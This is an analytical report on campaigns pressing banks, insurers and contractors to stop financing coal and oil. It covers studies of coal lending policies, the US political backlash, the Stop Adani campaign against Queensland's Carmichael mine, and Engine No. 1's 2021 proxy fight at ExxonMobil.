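There is some evidence that public pressure works. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) found that banks under media pressure were more likely than others to cut loans for mountaintop removal, a form of coal mining that blasts the tops off mountains. Carradori and colleagues found that unlisted insurers and those selling specialist cover, which have less need to please the public, were less likely to restrict coal. But insurers from countries with stronger climate policies were more likely to restrict it, which suggests that government policy also played a part.

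### Coal first

The campaigns won far more on coal than on oil and gas. Green and Vallée identified 82 banks that issued coal policies between 2014 and 2021, and IEEFA's *200 and Counting* found more than 200 financial institutions of all kinds with coal policies. Among insurers, Allianz stopped selling stand-alone cover for thermal coal mines (those that supply power stations) in 2018. By 2022, 41 insurers had coal exit policies, up from 35 a year earlier, according to Coal Action Network's *How global insurers compare on fossil fuels in 2022*. The American insurers AIG and Travelers were among the additions.

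Those 41 companies had 62 percent of the reinsurance market but only 39 percent of the market for primary insurance, the kind a mine buys. A year earlier, Insure Our Future's *Insurers' support for oil and gas undermines climate targets* had exaggerated in describing coal as "nearly uninsurable".

Oil and gas restrictions came later. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that five major insurers adopted them in 2021, seven in 2022 and four in 2023. Munich Re, one of the seven in 2022, said it would stop backing new oil and gas fields from April 2023.

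Coal was probably an easier concession for banks because the industry was already declining in many of their home markets. Wells Fargo noted in its coal policy that coal's share of American electricity had fallen from 50 percent in 2005 to 30 percent in 2017, and that an index of large coal companies' shares had lost more than 90 percent between 2011 and 2017. A bank gives up little business by promising to lend less to such an industry, whereas oil and gas companies are bigger clients with better prospects.

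The policies also vary widely. From 2020, the Japanese bank MUFG refused to finance new coal power plants and mountaintop removal projects, but it could still lend to the companies behind them. Barclays ruled out finance for new and expanded coal mines and plants. It also began to drop whole companies if they earned more than a set share of their revenue from coal. The limit was 50 percent in 2020, falling to 30 percent in 2025 and 10 percent in 2030.

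If a bank refuses to finance a mine but gives a general loan to the company that owns it, the company can spend the loan on the mine. In 2025, only 4.2 percent of the fossil fuel deals that *Banking on Climate Chaos* recorded were purely for a project, so a policy that covers only projects leaves out nearly all of them.

### Green and Vallée's study of coal lending

It is hard to tell from lending totals whether these policies have any effect, because a coal company in trouble may borrow less whatever its banks promise. Green and Vallée tried to separate how much banks were willing to lend from how much companies wanted to borrow.

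The study covers 486 companies from Urgewald's list of 935 coal mining and power companies. Together, the 486 mined about 75 percent of the world's coal. The study uses 7,023 loans and 12,886 bonds issued for them between 2005 and 2021. It also turns each bank's coal policy into a set of rules that a computer can apply, and measures the policy's strength as the fraction of a standard list of coal deals that it forbids. At full strength, MUFG's policy scores 0.14 and Barclays' scores 0.93. A bank without a policy scores zero.

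First they compared banks that served the same company in the same year. The company raised significantly less from the banks with strong policies. If it had simply wanted less money, it should have borrowed less from all of them.

That comparison can't show whether the company found the money elsewhere, so they next gave each company a score for its exposure to the policies:

exposure of company *f* in year *t* = Σ *w*(*f*, *b*) × *S*(*b*, *t*).

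Here *w*(*f*, *b*) is the share of the company's financing that came from bank *b* between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed, and *S*(*b*, *t*) is the strength of that bank's policy in year *t*. The sum runs over all the company's banks. A company that raised half its money from MUFG and half from Barclays would eventually score 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.93, or about 0.54. One that used only banks without policies would score zero. Because the shares date from before the policies, a company can't lower its score by switching banks.

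Green and Vallée compared companies of similar size in the same country, so that a national carbon tax or a fall in local demand for coal would affect all the companies being compared. In their January 2024 draft, a company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher borrowed about 20 percent less a year. By September, they had revised this to about 15 percent. Small companies and those most dependent on coal lost the most.

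They then followed 4,100 generating units at coal power plants. Before 2015, the owner's exposure did not predict which plants would close. After 2015, a plant whose owner was one standard deviation more exposed was 41 percent more likely to close in any given year. Emissions also fell at plants that stayed open, probably because they ran less.

The study's estimate could be biased, mainly because companies with worse prospects may have happened to use the banks that later restricted coal lending. Green and Vallée found that neither a bank's earlier coal lending nor its coal clients' earlier borrowing predicted how strict its policy would be. This is fairly convincing, but five banks account for 88 percent of the weight in the estimate, so something peculiar to those banks' clients could still distort it.

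The link between borrowing and closures is also not straightforward, because borrowing fell mainly among mining companies, while the closures were of power plants. Green and Vallée suggest that power companies could still raise money for cleaner projects, which most policies allow, and so moved away from coal without borrowing less. That is plausible, but it means the closures may have happened more because banks encouraged companies to invest in cleaner projects than because banks lent them less.

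The 2024 draft of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions by the early 2020s. The journal version puts the figure at 0.62 gigaton. Coal power emits roughly ten gigatons a year, so that would be about one percent of its emissions over seven years. This is a large reduction for voluntary promises, but very small compared with what the climate needs. The draft also estimated that the existing policies would deliver 12 percent of the cuts in coal power emissions needed by 2050 to keep warming below 2 degrees, and that extending them to every plant would deliver 43 percent.

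### How far other lenders filled the gap

The best example is CONSOL Energy, an American coal company that had a $400 million credit line from 14 banks. When it sought to extend the line, nine of the banks left, including Citibank, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, withdrawing about $280 million. Some of the remaining banks increased their share, and five smaller banks joined, among them Summit Community Bank and City National Bank of West Virginia. Together they added about $140 million, half of what CONSOL had lost, which left it with a credit line of $260 million.

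Across their whole sample, Green and Vallée found no significant increase in borrowing from banks without coal policies, and no sign that companies issued more shares instead. The later results show a small, only weakly significant rise in borrowing from lenders other than banks. The Australian miner Whitehaven Coal seems to have found it harder to raise money. Its finance chief, Kevin Ball, called its banking relationships strong in 2020, but said in 2023, "It is increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding."

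Earlier bank policies had achieved much less. Haushalter and colleagues studied promises to stop financing mountaintop removal and found no meaningful change in average lending or in the mining itself. Sachdeva and colleagues (2023) studied Operation Choke Point, a programme in which American regulators pressed some banks to drop certain legal but disreputable businesses, and found that the businesses switched to other lenders. Green and Vallée think the number of banks involved explains the difference. A borrower can easily get around a few refusals, but most large coal lenders had adopted some kind of policy.

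Fossil fuel companies that still find a lender may pay more to borrow. The University of Zurich's *Climate policy risk and the pricing of bank loans* summarises research by Delis and colleagues, who found that companies with larger fossil fuel reserves pay higher interest rates, especially since the Paris Agreement of 2015. But banks may simply be charging for the risk of stricter laws, in which case campaigners had little to do with the higher rates.

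The campaigns have little influence in China, because a policy at a Western bank such as Barclays does not affect coal companies that never needed its financing. In 2025 Chinese companies received more than four-fifths of the big banks' financing for companies expanding coal mines or coal power. Chinese banks send 86 percent of their fossil fuel financing to Chinese companies, so they are mostly not financing miners that Western banks have dropped.

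### Mines that lost their insurance

Insurance contracts are private, which makes insurers' promises hard to check. Carradori and colleagues therefore filed freedom of information requests for the insurance certificates of American coal mines. They matched the certificates to Insure Our Future's scorecards and to official records of which mines were operating.

Insurers acted on their coal policies, but only partly. The typical mine had used several insurers, so the researchers could compare how different insurers treated the same mine. After an insurer adopted a coal policy, the chance that it was covering a given mine fell by 12.7 percentage points, from about 41 percent. Insurers with stricter policies withdrew more. They were more likely to drop liability cover for accidents that harm outsiders than cover that protects miners.

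Other insurers replaced about 64 percent of the lost relationships, but mines that had depended on an insurer that later adopted a policy still became 2.8 percentage points more likely to be abandoned, compared with an average rate of 11 percent. A mine that ended up with one fewer insurer became about 12 percentage points more likely to be abandoned.

The effect doesn't seem to come from insurers dropping mines that were dangerous or about to fail and would have closed anyway. It was no larger at mines with poor safety records and, if anything, was stronger where coal prices were high. The study doesn't establish how much less coal people burned, since other mines can produce more when one closes. Still, insurers can close a mine outright by refusing to cover it, which investors almost certainly can't do by selling its owner's shares.

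### The backlash in the United States

Politicians in coal and oil states responded with boycotts of their own. Texas passed the best-known law in 2021. With some exceptions, it requires state pension funds to sell their shares in financial companies that the state decides are boycotting energy companies, and bars public bodies from signing large contracts with those financial companies. In 2022 West Virginia barred five firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, from state banking contracts. Under these laws, a bank that gave in to climate campaigners and stopped financing coal risked losing a state's business as well as a few mining clients.

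The states could also use antitrust law. An insurer can decide on its own not to cover coal, but competing insurers that agree to refuse a customer may be breaking the law, much as they would be if they fixed prices. Campaigners had encouraged financial companies to join alliances, because a company can make a promise more easily when its competitors make it too. This exposed the members to accusations that they had formed a cartel.

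The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, which insurers founded in 2021 with United Nations backing, was the first to collapse. Its members promised to cut the emissions of the businesses they insured to net zero by 2050. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. In May, attorneys general from 23 states wrote to the members to question whether the alliance was legal, and AXA, Allianz and Swiss Re left within weeks. The alliance closed in 2024, before any court had ruled on whether it violated antitrust law.

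The banks' equivalent, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, lasted longer. In October 2022, the attorneys general of 19 states demanded documents about it from six large American banks, but the banks stayed in until Donald Trump won the 2024 election. All six had left by early January 2025. The twelve biggest financiers of fossil fuels all eventually quit, according to DeSmog's *Fossil Fuel Financing Surged to $906 Billion in 2025* (2026), and the alliance shut down in October 2025. The Trump administration has since issued executive orders that press banks to keep serving fossil fuel companies.

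The end of the alliances may have harmed the climate less than it seemed from the headlines. Sastry and colleagues (2023), cited by Green and Vallée, found that banks with broad climate commitments did not withdraw from polluting companies any more than other banks did. Coal lending fell in Green and Vallée's data because of bans on specific deals. Banks have begun to remove those bans as well.

JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs have replaced their coal exclusions with a promise to examine deals carefully. Both have also dropped their bans on Arctic oil and gas, as have the Canadian banks BMO and Royal Bank of Canada. Wells Fargo has given up its target of net-zero financing by 2050. European banks have retreated more discreetly. NatWest stopped requiring oil and gas clients to have a detailed plan for moving to cleaner energy around the time its client BP turned back to oil and gas. HSBC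 kept its commitments but added a preface that allows exceptions.

### Where the policies stand in late 2026

As of May 2026, 44 of the 65 largest banks had a coal policy, down from 46 a year earlier, and 34 had one for oil and gas. Only five refused to finance any new terminal for exporting liquefied natural gas (LNG), one of the fastest-growing parts of the gas business. Of the 15 North American banks among the 65, 12 had no effective limit on oil and gas.

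The money has returned to its level of five years ago:

| Year | Fossil fuel financing by the 65 largest banks |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $906 billion |
| 2022 | $804 billion |
| 2023 | $727 billion |
| 2024 | $843 billion |
| 2025 | $906 billion |

Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 figure is smaller than the 2021 figure. About 40 percent of the financing consists of credit lines, which the researchers count at their full limit each time a bank renews or changes them, even if the company never borrows the money. JPMorgan Chase told DeSmog that its own data were more accurate. Companies that are expanding fossil fuel production, pipelines or power plants received $508 billion of the 2025 total, but they may have spent some of it on other things.

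*Banking on Climate Chaos* attributes part of the rebound to weaker policies, though it acknowledges that it hasn't proved the link. Financing rose at JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs as they relaxed their rules, but it fell by 20 percent at BMO, which also relaxed its rules. Demand probably explains much of the increase, since the American LNG exporter Venture Global alone raised $32.9 billion in 2025, up from $4.5 billion the year before.

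European banks were more likely to cut back. BNP Paribas reduced its fossil fuel financing by 28 percent in 2025 and UBS by 36 percent, and La Banque Postale in France became the first bank in the ranking to provide none. In all, 26 of the 65 banks provided less than in 2024. American banks increased their financing, and their share of the worldwide total has grown from 28 percent in 2021 to 32 percent.

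Insurers seem to have kept more of their concessions on coal. Insure Our Future's *Our best insurance is to keep fossil fuels in the ground* credits the campaign with getting most insurers to stop covering new coal projects, but criticizes most of them for still covering oil and gas expansion. Some insurers are still tightening their policies. The Japanese insurer Sompo has announced that from 2035 it will refuse large polluters that have no plan to reach net zero, and its rival Tokio Marine has set a similar deadline of 2030.

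Very few financial companies have promised to leave fossil fuels altogether. Argus Media's *Institutions lack fossil finance phaseout plans* (2026) reports that the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit, assessed 400 banks, insurers and investors in 2026 and found only two that had committed both to stop new fossil fuel financing and to phase out their existing financing. They were the Swiss bank Zürcher Kantonalbank and the Dutch bank ING, whose fossil fuel financing rose by 11 percent in 2025.

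## Stop Adani: the campaign against one coal mine's contractors, insurers and lenders

The Carmichael coal mine in central Queensland is the clearest test of whether campaigners can stop a project by cutting it off from its suppliers. The Stop Adani campaign pressed banks, insurers and contractors not to work with the mine, which is owned by the Indian conglomerate Adani Group. The mine opened anyway, more than five years late and at about a fifth of its planned size.

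Adani proposed the Carmichael coal mine in Queensland in 2010. It planned to produce 60 million tonnes of coal a year and build a 189-kilometre railway, at a cost of A$16.5 billion, according to the Queensland Coordinator-General's *Carmichael Coal Mine and Rail Project*. The Coordinator-General's *North Galilee Basin Rail Project* describes a second railway, running north to the port of Abbot Point, that could have carried 100 million tonnes a year. That would have left capacity for coal from other mines in the Galilee Basin, where nobody had mined coal before.

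By 2015 Adani expected to mine 2.3 billion tonnes of coal over 60 years. Environmental Law Australia's *Carmichael Coal Mine Case* estimates that mining and burning it would release about 4.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases. That is more than 0.5 percent of what the world could still emit, as of 2014, and be likely to keep warming below 2 degrees.

### Asking every supplier

The campaigners listed the companies that the mine might need, asked each one to rule out working on it, and published the answers. *The Adani List*, compiled by Market Forces, an Australian group that campaigns against fossil fuel finance, names more than 100 companies that ruled out working on the mine, from JPMorgan Chase to a tree-clearing contractor. Companies that gave no clear answer went on a separate list.

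Most of these companies gave up little, since a bank that never meant to lend to the mine lost nothing by saying so. Some of the answers were hardly refusals. Commonwealth Bank replied only that it was not among the banks that would be asked for money, and the chief executive of the insurance firm Asta was "not aware of" any association with the project. The total is therefore a better measure of how unpopular the mine had become than of how many suppliers Adani lost.

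### The banks and the railway loan

Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Barclays and several other large coal lenders ruled out the project in 2015, as did National Australia Bank. In 2017 Westpac limited its lending for new coal mines to basins that already produced coal, and to coal in the top 15 percent worldwide for energy content. These limits were enough to exclude Carmichael, which was in a new basin and had lower-energy coal than Queensland's established mines. ANZ ruled out the project that August.

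Adani then sought loans of A$2 billion to A$3 billion from China and elsewhere, according to Liew and Williams in *Adani to seek $2.3 billion of debt for Oz coal projects*. But four Chinese banks, including Bank of China and ICBC, told campaigners they did not intend to take part. This success is surprising because Western campaigns usually have little influence over Chinese lenders.

The other possible lender was the Australian government, whose Northern Australia Infrastructure Facility was considering a loan of about A$900 million for the railway. Queensland's Labor government vetoed the loan in 2017, when polls showed that Queenslanders opposed it. *Smaller Carmichael to start construction* connects the threat of a veto with Adani's later switch to a shorter, cheaper railway. The state government's veto was one of the most damaging refusals, and the campaign had helped make the loan unpopular.

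In November 2018 Adani announced it would pay for a smaller mine itself. By then it had failed to get money from more than 30 banks and other lenders, according to The Conversation's *Adani's new mini version of its mega mine still faces some big hurdles*.

### Contractors and insurers

Cardno, an engineering firm, said it would do no more work for Adani because the company had been "controversial with staff as well as other customers". Campaigners hope contractors will leave for reasons like this, but it is harder to tell why other contractors left. AECOM left after it had finished designing the railway, and in September 2018 it was reportedly trying to recover almost $17 million that Adani owed it. Downer, which was to provide services at the mine, cancelled its agreements with Adani by mutual consent.

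Adani found other companies to do the work. Martinus Rail, a privately held firm from Rockhampton, Queensland, took a A$100 million contract to build part of the railway, and the construction company BMD took another section. A contractor from a mining region probably has fewer customers who object to coal than a global engineering firm does. When the rail freight company Genesee & Wyoming declined to work on the project, Adani could haul the coal itself through its own Bowen Rail Company, which got locomotives from a Caterpillar subsidiary and wagons from the Chinese manufacturer CRRC.

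Insurance seemed a better target because Adani usually had to renew it every year, so an insurer that had already covered the mine could still refuse to renew. In June 2020 the Sydney Morning Herald named insurers that had covered work at Carmichael, using invoices from an employee of the mine's broker. Claims Journal (2020) reported that three of them, Liberty Mutual, HDI and AXA, then said they had no active policies for the mine and would not insure it in future. Apollo, another insurer, let its policy run out in September 2021. More than 40 insurers eventually refused to cover the mine.

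The refusals hurt the contractor BMD. According to Insurance News' *Coal war*, BMD told a parliamentary inquiry in 2021 that it could not insure its section of the railway against claims from the public or environmental damage. The lack of cover put BMD in breach of its contract with Adani and, it said, could threaten its ability to trade. Workers still finished the railway that September. Adani said it had the insurance it needed, some of it from the Lloyd's of London market, where many insurers operate and a broker needs only a few of them to agree.

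The inquiry was a sign of a backlash. Its chairman, George Christensen, was a Queensland politician sceptical of climate change. The Joint Standing Committee on Trade and Investment Growth's *The Prudential Regulation of Investment in Australia's Export Industries* (2021) recommended that the government recognise banking and insurance as essential services for businesses. After a change of government, the Australian Government (2024) replied in May 2024 that too much time had passed for a substantive response to the committee's first recommendation.

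### Siemens keeps its contract

On 10 December 2019 the German engineering company Siemens signed a contract worth about €18 million to supply signals for the railway. Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, called on Siemens to drop the contract while bushfires burned across Australia. On 12 January 2020 the company's chief executive, Joe Kaeser, announced it would keep the contract. The next day about a hundred protesters staged a "die-in" at its Munich headquarters, according to DW's *Activists outraged as Siemens backs Australian coal project* (2020).

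Kaeser (2020), in *Joe Kaeser on Adani Carmichael project*, argued that the mine would go ahead with or without Siemens, because competitors had also bid for the signalling work. He pointed out that the Australian government had approved the mine, and claimed that the Wangan and Jagalingou people, the traditional owners of the land, had too. The traditional owners were divided. Adani cites a vote of 294 to 1 in favour of its land agreement, but some opponents said Adani had paid people to attend. Kaeser also thought Siemens had no responsible way out of a signed contract, and wrote, "Had it been my own company, I may have acted differently." Siemens (2020) later explained that deliberately breaking the contract could have made it liable for unlimited damages.

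The campaign reached Siemens too late. Before Siemens signed on 10 December, the most it could lose by refusing (*C* in Johnston's rule) was the €18 million contract, which was tiny for a company with 385,000 employees. After it signed, *C* had no clear upper limit. Most of the banks had refused before committing any money, when they still had little to lose by refusing.

Siemens did make a smaller concession, a sustainability committee with outside members and the power to stop projects. It also secured the right to pull out if Adani broke its environmental obligations. Kaeser admitted that Siemens "should have been wiser about this project beforehand". By February some of its investors were criticising the contract too (Miller, 2020, *Investors criticise Siemens over Adani contract*).

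### The mine that Adani built

Construction of the mine began in June 2019. The first shipment of coal was ready for export on 29 December 2021 and left in January 2022. In 2024–25, its best year so far, the mine produced 12.9 million tonnes, less than a quarter of the yearly output originally planned, according to Modi (2026), in *Adani raises coal output at Australia's Carmichael mine*.

| | Original plan | Plan of November 2018 | Result |
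|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 60 million tonnes | 10–15 million tonnes, rising to 27.5 million | 11.4 million tonnes in 2025–26 |
| Cost | A$16.5 billion | A$2 billion | A$2.5 billion |
| Railway | New 189 km line, with another planned to the port | Narrow-gauge line joining an existing railway | 200 km narrow-gauge line |
| First coal exports | 2016 | No date announced | January 2022 |

Adani's Australian subsidiary, Bravus Mining and Resources (2025), announced an investment that would raise the mine's output to 16 million tonnes a year within four years. The mine already has approval for up to 60 million tonnes.

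### How much the campaign changed

The refusals can't explain the whole delay. Mining Weekly's *Carmichael coal mine project, Australia* gives 2016 as the original date for the first exports, but Adani did not get its mining lease until April of that year. Opponents had challenged the mine in court, and Adani lost its federal approval in August 2015 because the environment minister had not considered official advice on two threatened reptiles. Once construction began, Adani took two and a half years to have coal ready, so even if fully funded in April 2016, it could hardly have exported any before late 2018. The refusals can therefore explain at most about three years of the delay, and Adani was still waiting for some environmental approvals during those years.

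The price of coal is the main rival explanation for the banks' refusals. In late 2014 one analyst estimated that the mine needed a price of $100 to $110 a tonne, but in 2015 coal was selling for about US$60. BankTrack's *Remote Prospects* had called the project "uncommercial for investors", so campaigners were making a financial argument to banks as well as an environmental one. By 2018 the price had recovered to about US$115, and the banks still did not lend. This is only weak evidence of the campaign's influence, because a lender cares about prices over many years, and Carmichael's coal is worth less than the standard kind.

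Refusals to fund Adani's other Australian businesses are better evidence. Lucas Dow, the head of Adani Australia, said banks had also refused to deal with its Rugby Run solar farm, according to InQueensland's *Adani accuses banks of acting against national interest* (2021). He had reason to exaggerate the boycott, but a low coal price would not explain why a bank would turn down a solar farm.

Adani's port at Abbot Point could not complete a bond sale to refinance $410 million of debt, and in March 2020 the rating agency Fitch cut the port's rating to junk, according to Euromoney's *Banks hit by 'fraud' complaint to SEC over Adani SLB coal links*. Another Adani company had to lend the port A$270 million. Bond markets were in turmoil that month because of the pandemic, so the campaign was probably not the only cause. But several investors told campaigners that they had sold the port's bonds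 or would not buy any more.

The smaller design might have made sense even without a campaign, given the uncertain coal price. The original plan would have cost about A$275 per tonne of yearly output, while the finished project cost about A$220 at its 2025–26 output, largely because Adani could use an existing railway for the last part of the route. But Environmental Law Australia lists lack of finance among Adani's reasons for shrinking the project, alongside the project's poor outlook and the wish to save money, and the loan veto removed the obvious way to pay for the bigger railway.

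The mine's reduced size matters more for the climate than its delay. Each tonne of coal leads to about two tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, so a mine producing 60 million tonnes a year would be responsible for roughly 120 million tonnes of emissions annually, compared with about 23 million for the present mine. The campaign deserves credit for only part of the difference, because Adani might never have reached 60 million tonnes anyway and power stations can buy coal from other mines.

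### The 2019 election

In April 2019 Bob Brown, a former leader of the Australian Greens, led a convoy of vehicles to Queensland to protest against the mine. The next month the conservative coalition unexpectedly won the federal election, helped by a swing away from Labor in Queensland. Many people blamed the convoy, arguing that coal districts voted for the parties that defended the mine because outsiders had come to tell them to give up their jobs. Matthew Canavan, the resources minister, used the result against the campaign when he wrote to Kaeser that December, "The Australian people clearly voted to support Adani".

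The other reading is that Labor lost mainly for reasons unrelated to the mine. The party's own review blamed the defeat on a weak strategy, a cluttered set of policies and an unpopular leader. But it found that the party's ambiguity about Adani and some anti-coal rhetoric had badly hurt it in coal-mining communities. In polling by the Australia Institute, a think tank critical of the mine, 44 percent opposed the mine and 30 percent supported it, which makes Canavan's claim about the whole country doubtful. Both readings can be partly right, because a mine can be unpopular nationally and supporting it can still win votes where people expect to work in it.

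The convoy's effect is hard to separate from that of the jobs Adani had promised, or of Labor's attempts to please both sides. But the election seems to have helped the mine. In late 2018 Adani complained that governments had been reviewing some of its environmental plans for two years. Queensland's Labor government approved the last of them less than four weeks after the election.

### An owner with its own money

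Pressure on secondary targets works only if the main target needs them, and the Adani Group could do much of their work itself. It owned the port and the company that ran the trains. Adani (2018) announced that the group expected to use all the coal from the mine's first phase itself. It therefore did not have to sign up outside customers before starting.

Because Adani funded the mine itself, a bank could also support it through a general loan to the parent company without breaking a promise not to finance the mine directly. Fifty-five banks had ruled out direct finance by 2022, according to Counterview's *Adani Carmichael Coal Mine destroying cultural artifacts of indigenous Australians* (2022), but Wangan and Jagalingou campaigners were still asking HSBC, JPMorgan Chase and MUFG to stop financing the whole group. HSBC and JPMorgan Chase had both promised not to finance new coal mines of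 this kind.

Adani's Australian business lost A$365 million in the year to March 2023, mostly because of exchange-rate changes on US$2.7 billion of loans, according to InQueensland's *Bravus talks up Carmichael's coal targets but bottom line sees red* (2023). Its operating loss was A$132 million.

Adani was willing to put only about A$2 billion of its own money into the revised project, far less than the A$16.5 billion of the original plan. The refusals did not stop the mine, but they probably helped keep it small. They constrain Adani less now that the mine sells more than 11 million tonnes a year, because the company can put the revenue towards the expansion and needs less from banks.

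## Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil and the fate of climate resolutions

ExxonMobil depends on banks even less than Adani does. Its operations brought in $52 billion of cash in 2025, according to ExxonMobil's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026), so it can drill without borrowing. But its shareholders elect the board, which hires the chief executive and oversees how the company spends its money. In May 2021 a small hedge fund called Engine No. 1 persuaded shareholders to replace three of Exxon's twelve directors. It was the best-known victory for investors who would rather vote their shares than sell them, and Exxon has since made such a victory harder to repeat.

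### The case against the board

Engine No. 1 opened on 1 December 2020 and announced within a week that it would nominate four directors to Exxon's board. The $250 million fund held about 0.02 percent of Exxon's shares, according to ESG Investor's *Exxon Exits*. CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, owned more than $300 million of Exxon stock and backed the four candidates from the start.

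Van Wert (2021) recounts in *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* that Engine No. 1's case was mostly about money. Exxon's market value had halved since 2010, while its net debt had grown from $8 billion to $63 billion. The fund estimated that Exxon was investing in oil and gas that would be profitable only above $87 a barrel, compared with $47 to $60 for its rivals. The most expensive reserves are the first to become worthless if climate policy reduces demand, so the fund could present climate change as a threat to Exxon's profits. Exxon planned to spend only $3 billion on hydrogen and carbon capture over five years, or 2.4 percent of its capital spending.

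Engine No. 1 also argued that the board was too weak to challenge the executives, because none of its independent members had worked in the oil and gas industry. The fund's four candidates all knew the energy business. Kaisa Hietala had built up the renewable diesel business at the Finnish refiner Neste, and Gregory Goff had run the American refiner Andeavor. Alexander Karsner was a former US assistant secretary of energy, and Anders Runevad had run the wind turbine maker Vestas.

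Exxon made several concessions before the vote. It appointed one new director in February and two in March, which won over another hedge fund, D.E. Shaw. It also started a low-carbon business and began disclosing the emissions from burning its products, according to Inside Climate News' *The Activist Investor Who Shook Up the Board at ExxonMobil*. A proxy fight threatens directors' seats, which probably makes them quicker to concede than an advisory resolution would.

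### How such a small shareholder won

Sharfman (2021) explains in *The Illusion of Success* that an activist hedge fund usually buys 5 to 10 percent of a company before starting a campaign, because it needs a large profit on its shares to cover the campaign's cost. Engine No. 1 had less than $40 million of Exxon stock and a campaign budget of $30 million, so its shares would have had to rise by more than 75 percent just to pay for the campaign. Sharfman thinks the fund's real gain was publicity for the investment products it was about to sell.

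Engine No. 1's small stake mattered less for winning the proxy fight, because other shareholders could supply the votes. Each Exxon share carries one vote, so no founder could outvote everyone else. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, controlled about 21 percent of the shares. Holders of only 72 percent of the shares voted, so the three managers had almost 30 percent of the votes cast.

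BlackRock and Vanguard were unlikely allies, since they had supported less than 5 percent of resolutions on environmental, social and governance issues between 2015 and 2019. But an index fund has to keep its Exxon shares as long as Exxon is in the index, so it can't respond to bad management by selling. Charlie Penner, who led the campaign, held more than a hundred meetings with large investors and argued that Exxon was badly managed. He also won support from the two main proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, which advise investors on how to vote. ISS recommended three of his candidates and Glass Lewis two.

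Sixteen people stood for twelve seats, and the twelve with the most votes won. The table shows Engine No. 1's four candidates and Douglas Oberhelman, the losing Exxon candidate with the most votes. The large public pension funds supported all four of Engine No. 1's candidates.

| Candidate | Votes | Support from the three index fund managers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaisa Hietala | 1,511 million | BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street | Elected |
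| Gregory Goff | 1,426 million | BlackRock, Vanguard | Elected |
| Alexander Karsner | 1,218 million | BlackRock, State Street | Elected |
| Douglas Oberhelman (Exxon) | 1,145 million | Not listed | Lost |
| Anders Runevad | 295 million | None | Lost |

Runevad had the support of the pension funds but not of the index fund managers or the proxy advisers, and he got a fifth as many votes as Hietala. The investors who cared most about the climate could not have elected anybody by themselves. Karsner beat Oberhelman by only 73 million votes, and Exxon did not announce his win until 2 June. State Street now holds about 215 million Exxon shares. If it held a similar number in 2021, Karsner would have lost without its votes.

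Votes on resolutions at the same meeting also depended on how campaigners framed the issue. A request for a report on Exxon's climate lobbying sounded like ordinary oversight and got 64 percent of the vote, while a request for a report on its environmental spending, which supporters presented as a "greenwashing audit", got 5 percent.

### What the new directors changed

Andrew Logan of Ceres, an American investor network focused on sustainability, thinks the vote had a "material impact". He told ESG Investor that Exxon had refused for 20 years to set even a simple target for cutting emissions, and had never let even its largest investors meet the board. After the vote, Exxon hired outsiders as finance chief and as head of its low-carbon business. It also promised net-zero emissions by 2030 from the operations it runs in the Permian Basin, the shale oil region of Texas and New Mexico.

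Exxon also announced that it would spend $15 billion on low-carbon projects over six years, or $2.5 billion a year, about four times the rate it had planned before the campaign. Looking back after a year, Penner called the disclosures, the targets and the extra spending "low-hanging fruit", and said the money would do good only if Exxon chose sensible projects. He put more weight on a change in its production plans. Before the campaign Exxon had intended to grow production by 25 percent, but by May 2022 it was planning to hold it steady.

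Then Exxon bought Pioneer Natural Resources, another Permian producer, for $60 billion, equal to 24 years of low-carbon spending at the promised rate. Exxon's Permian production rose from the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day at the time of the proxy fight to 1.3 million after the purchase, and Exxon expected it to reach 2 million in 2027. *The Revolution That Wasn't*, published by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights as the purchase closed in May 2024, accuses Engine No. 1's directors of having "rolled over".

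Exxon promised to bring Pioneer's fields to net zero by 2035, but this covers only the emissions from producing the oil and gas. Customers release far more when they burn it. Pioneer was already pumping much of the oil in the jump to 1.3 million barrels a day, so the planned increase of another 700,000 barrels a day matters more. Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so that increase would add about 100 million tonnes a year, more than four times the Carmichael mine's present total. Other companies might produce some of that oil if Exxon didn't.

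The purchase was consistent with the argument that had won the proxy fight. Penner had objected to projects that need decades of strong demand to pay off, such as a gas export project in Mozambique. Shale wells start producing quickly and decline quickly, and he had said during the campaign that most of Exxon's Permian investments looked good. A spokesman for Engine No. 1 defended the deal, saying, "We need oil and gas in the short-term." BlackRock and Vanguard had voted for better returns and a more competent board, and never agreed that Exxon should sell less oil.

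Sharfman concluded that "nothing was really accomplished". He complained that Engine No. 1 had no specific plan for turning Exxon into a clean energy company, and that such campaigns distract people from the need for governments to act. He wrote only months after the vote, too early to judge directors who oversee projects lasting decades. "Nothing" is also too strong, given the new targets and the access that Logan describes. But the Pioneer deal supports his larger point. The campaign made Exxon's board easier to reach and probably made its drilling somewhat cleaner, but it did not move the company away from oil. Penner himself said that investors could not replace regulation, and that the oil majors produce only about 15 percent of the world's supply.

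Two of the three directors, Hietala and Karsner, are still on the board. Exxon's 2026 proxy statement lists them as directors since 2021 and does not include Goff. He resigned in October 2024 to pursue other business, according to *Exxon Mobil director resigns to explore new ventures* (2024). Hietala and Karsner now stand as the board's own candidates, and ExxonMobil's *Summary of 2026 Proxy Voting Results* (2026) records that shareholders re-elected both in May 2026 with 98 percent of the vote. Bloomberg Law's opinion article *In Exxon's Texas Move, Asset Manager Clout Eclipses Proxy Firms* (2026) says all three directors supported a company proposal in 2026, but Goff had already left the board.

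### How Exxon responded

Oil prices rose after 2021, and Engine No. 1 lost its best argument. A $100 investment in Exxon at the end of 2020 was worth $356 five years later, including dividends, compared with $228 for a group of its main rivals. Support for climate resolutions fell quickly. Follow This, a Dutch group that files them at oil companies, asked Exxon to set targets for the emissions from burning its products. Its proposal won 28 percent of the vote in 2022 and 11 percent in 2023. Exxon faced 13 shareholder resolutions in 2023, the most in recent years, and all failed.

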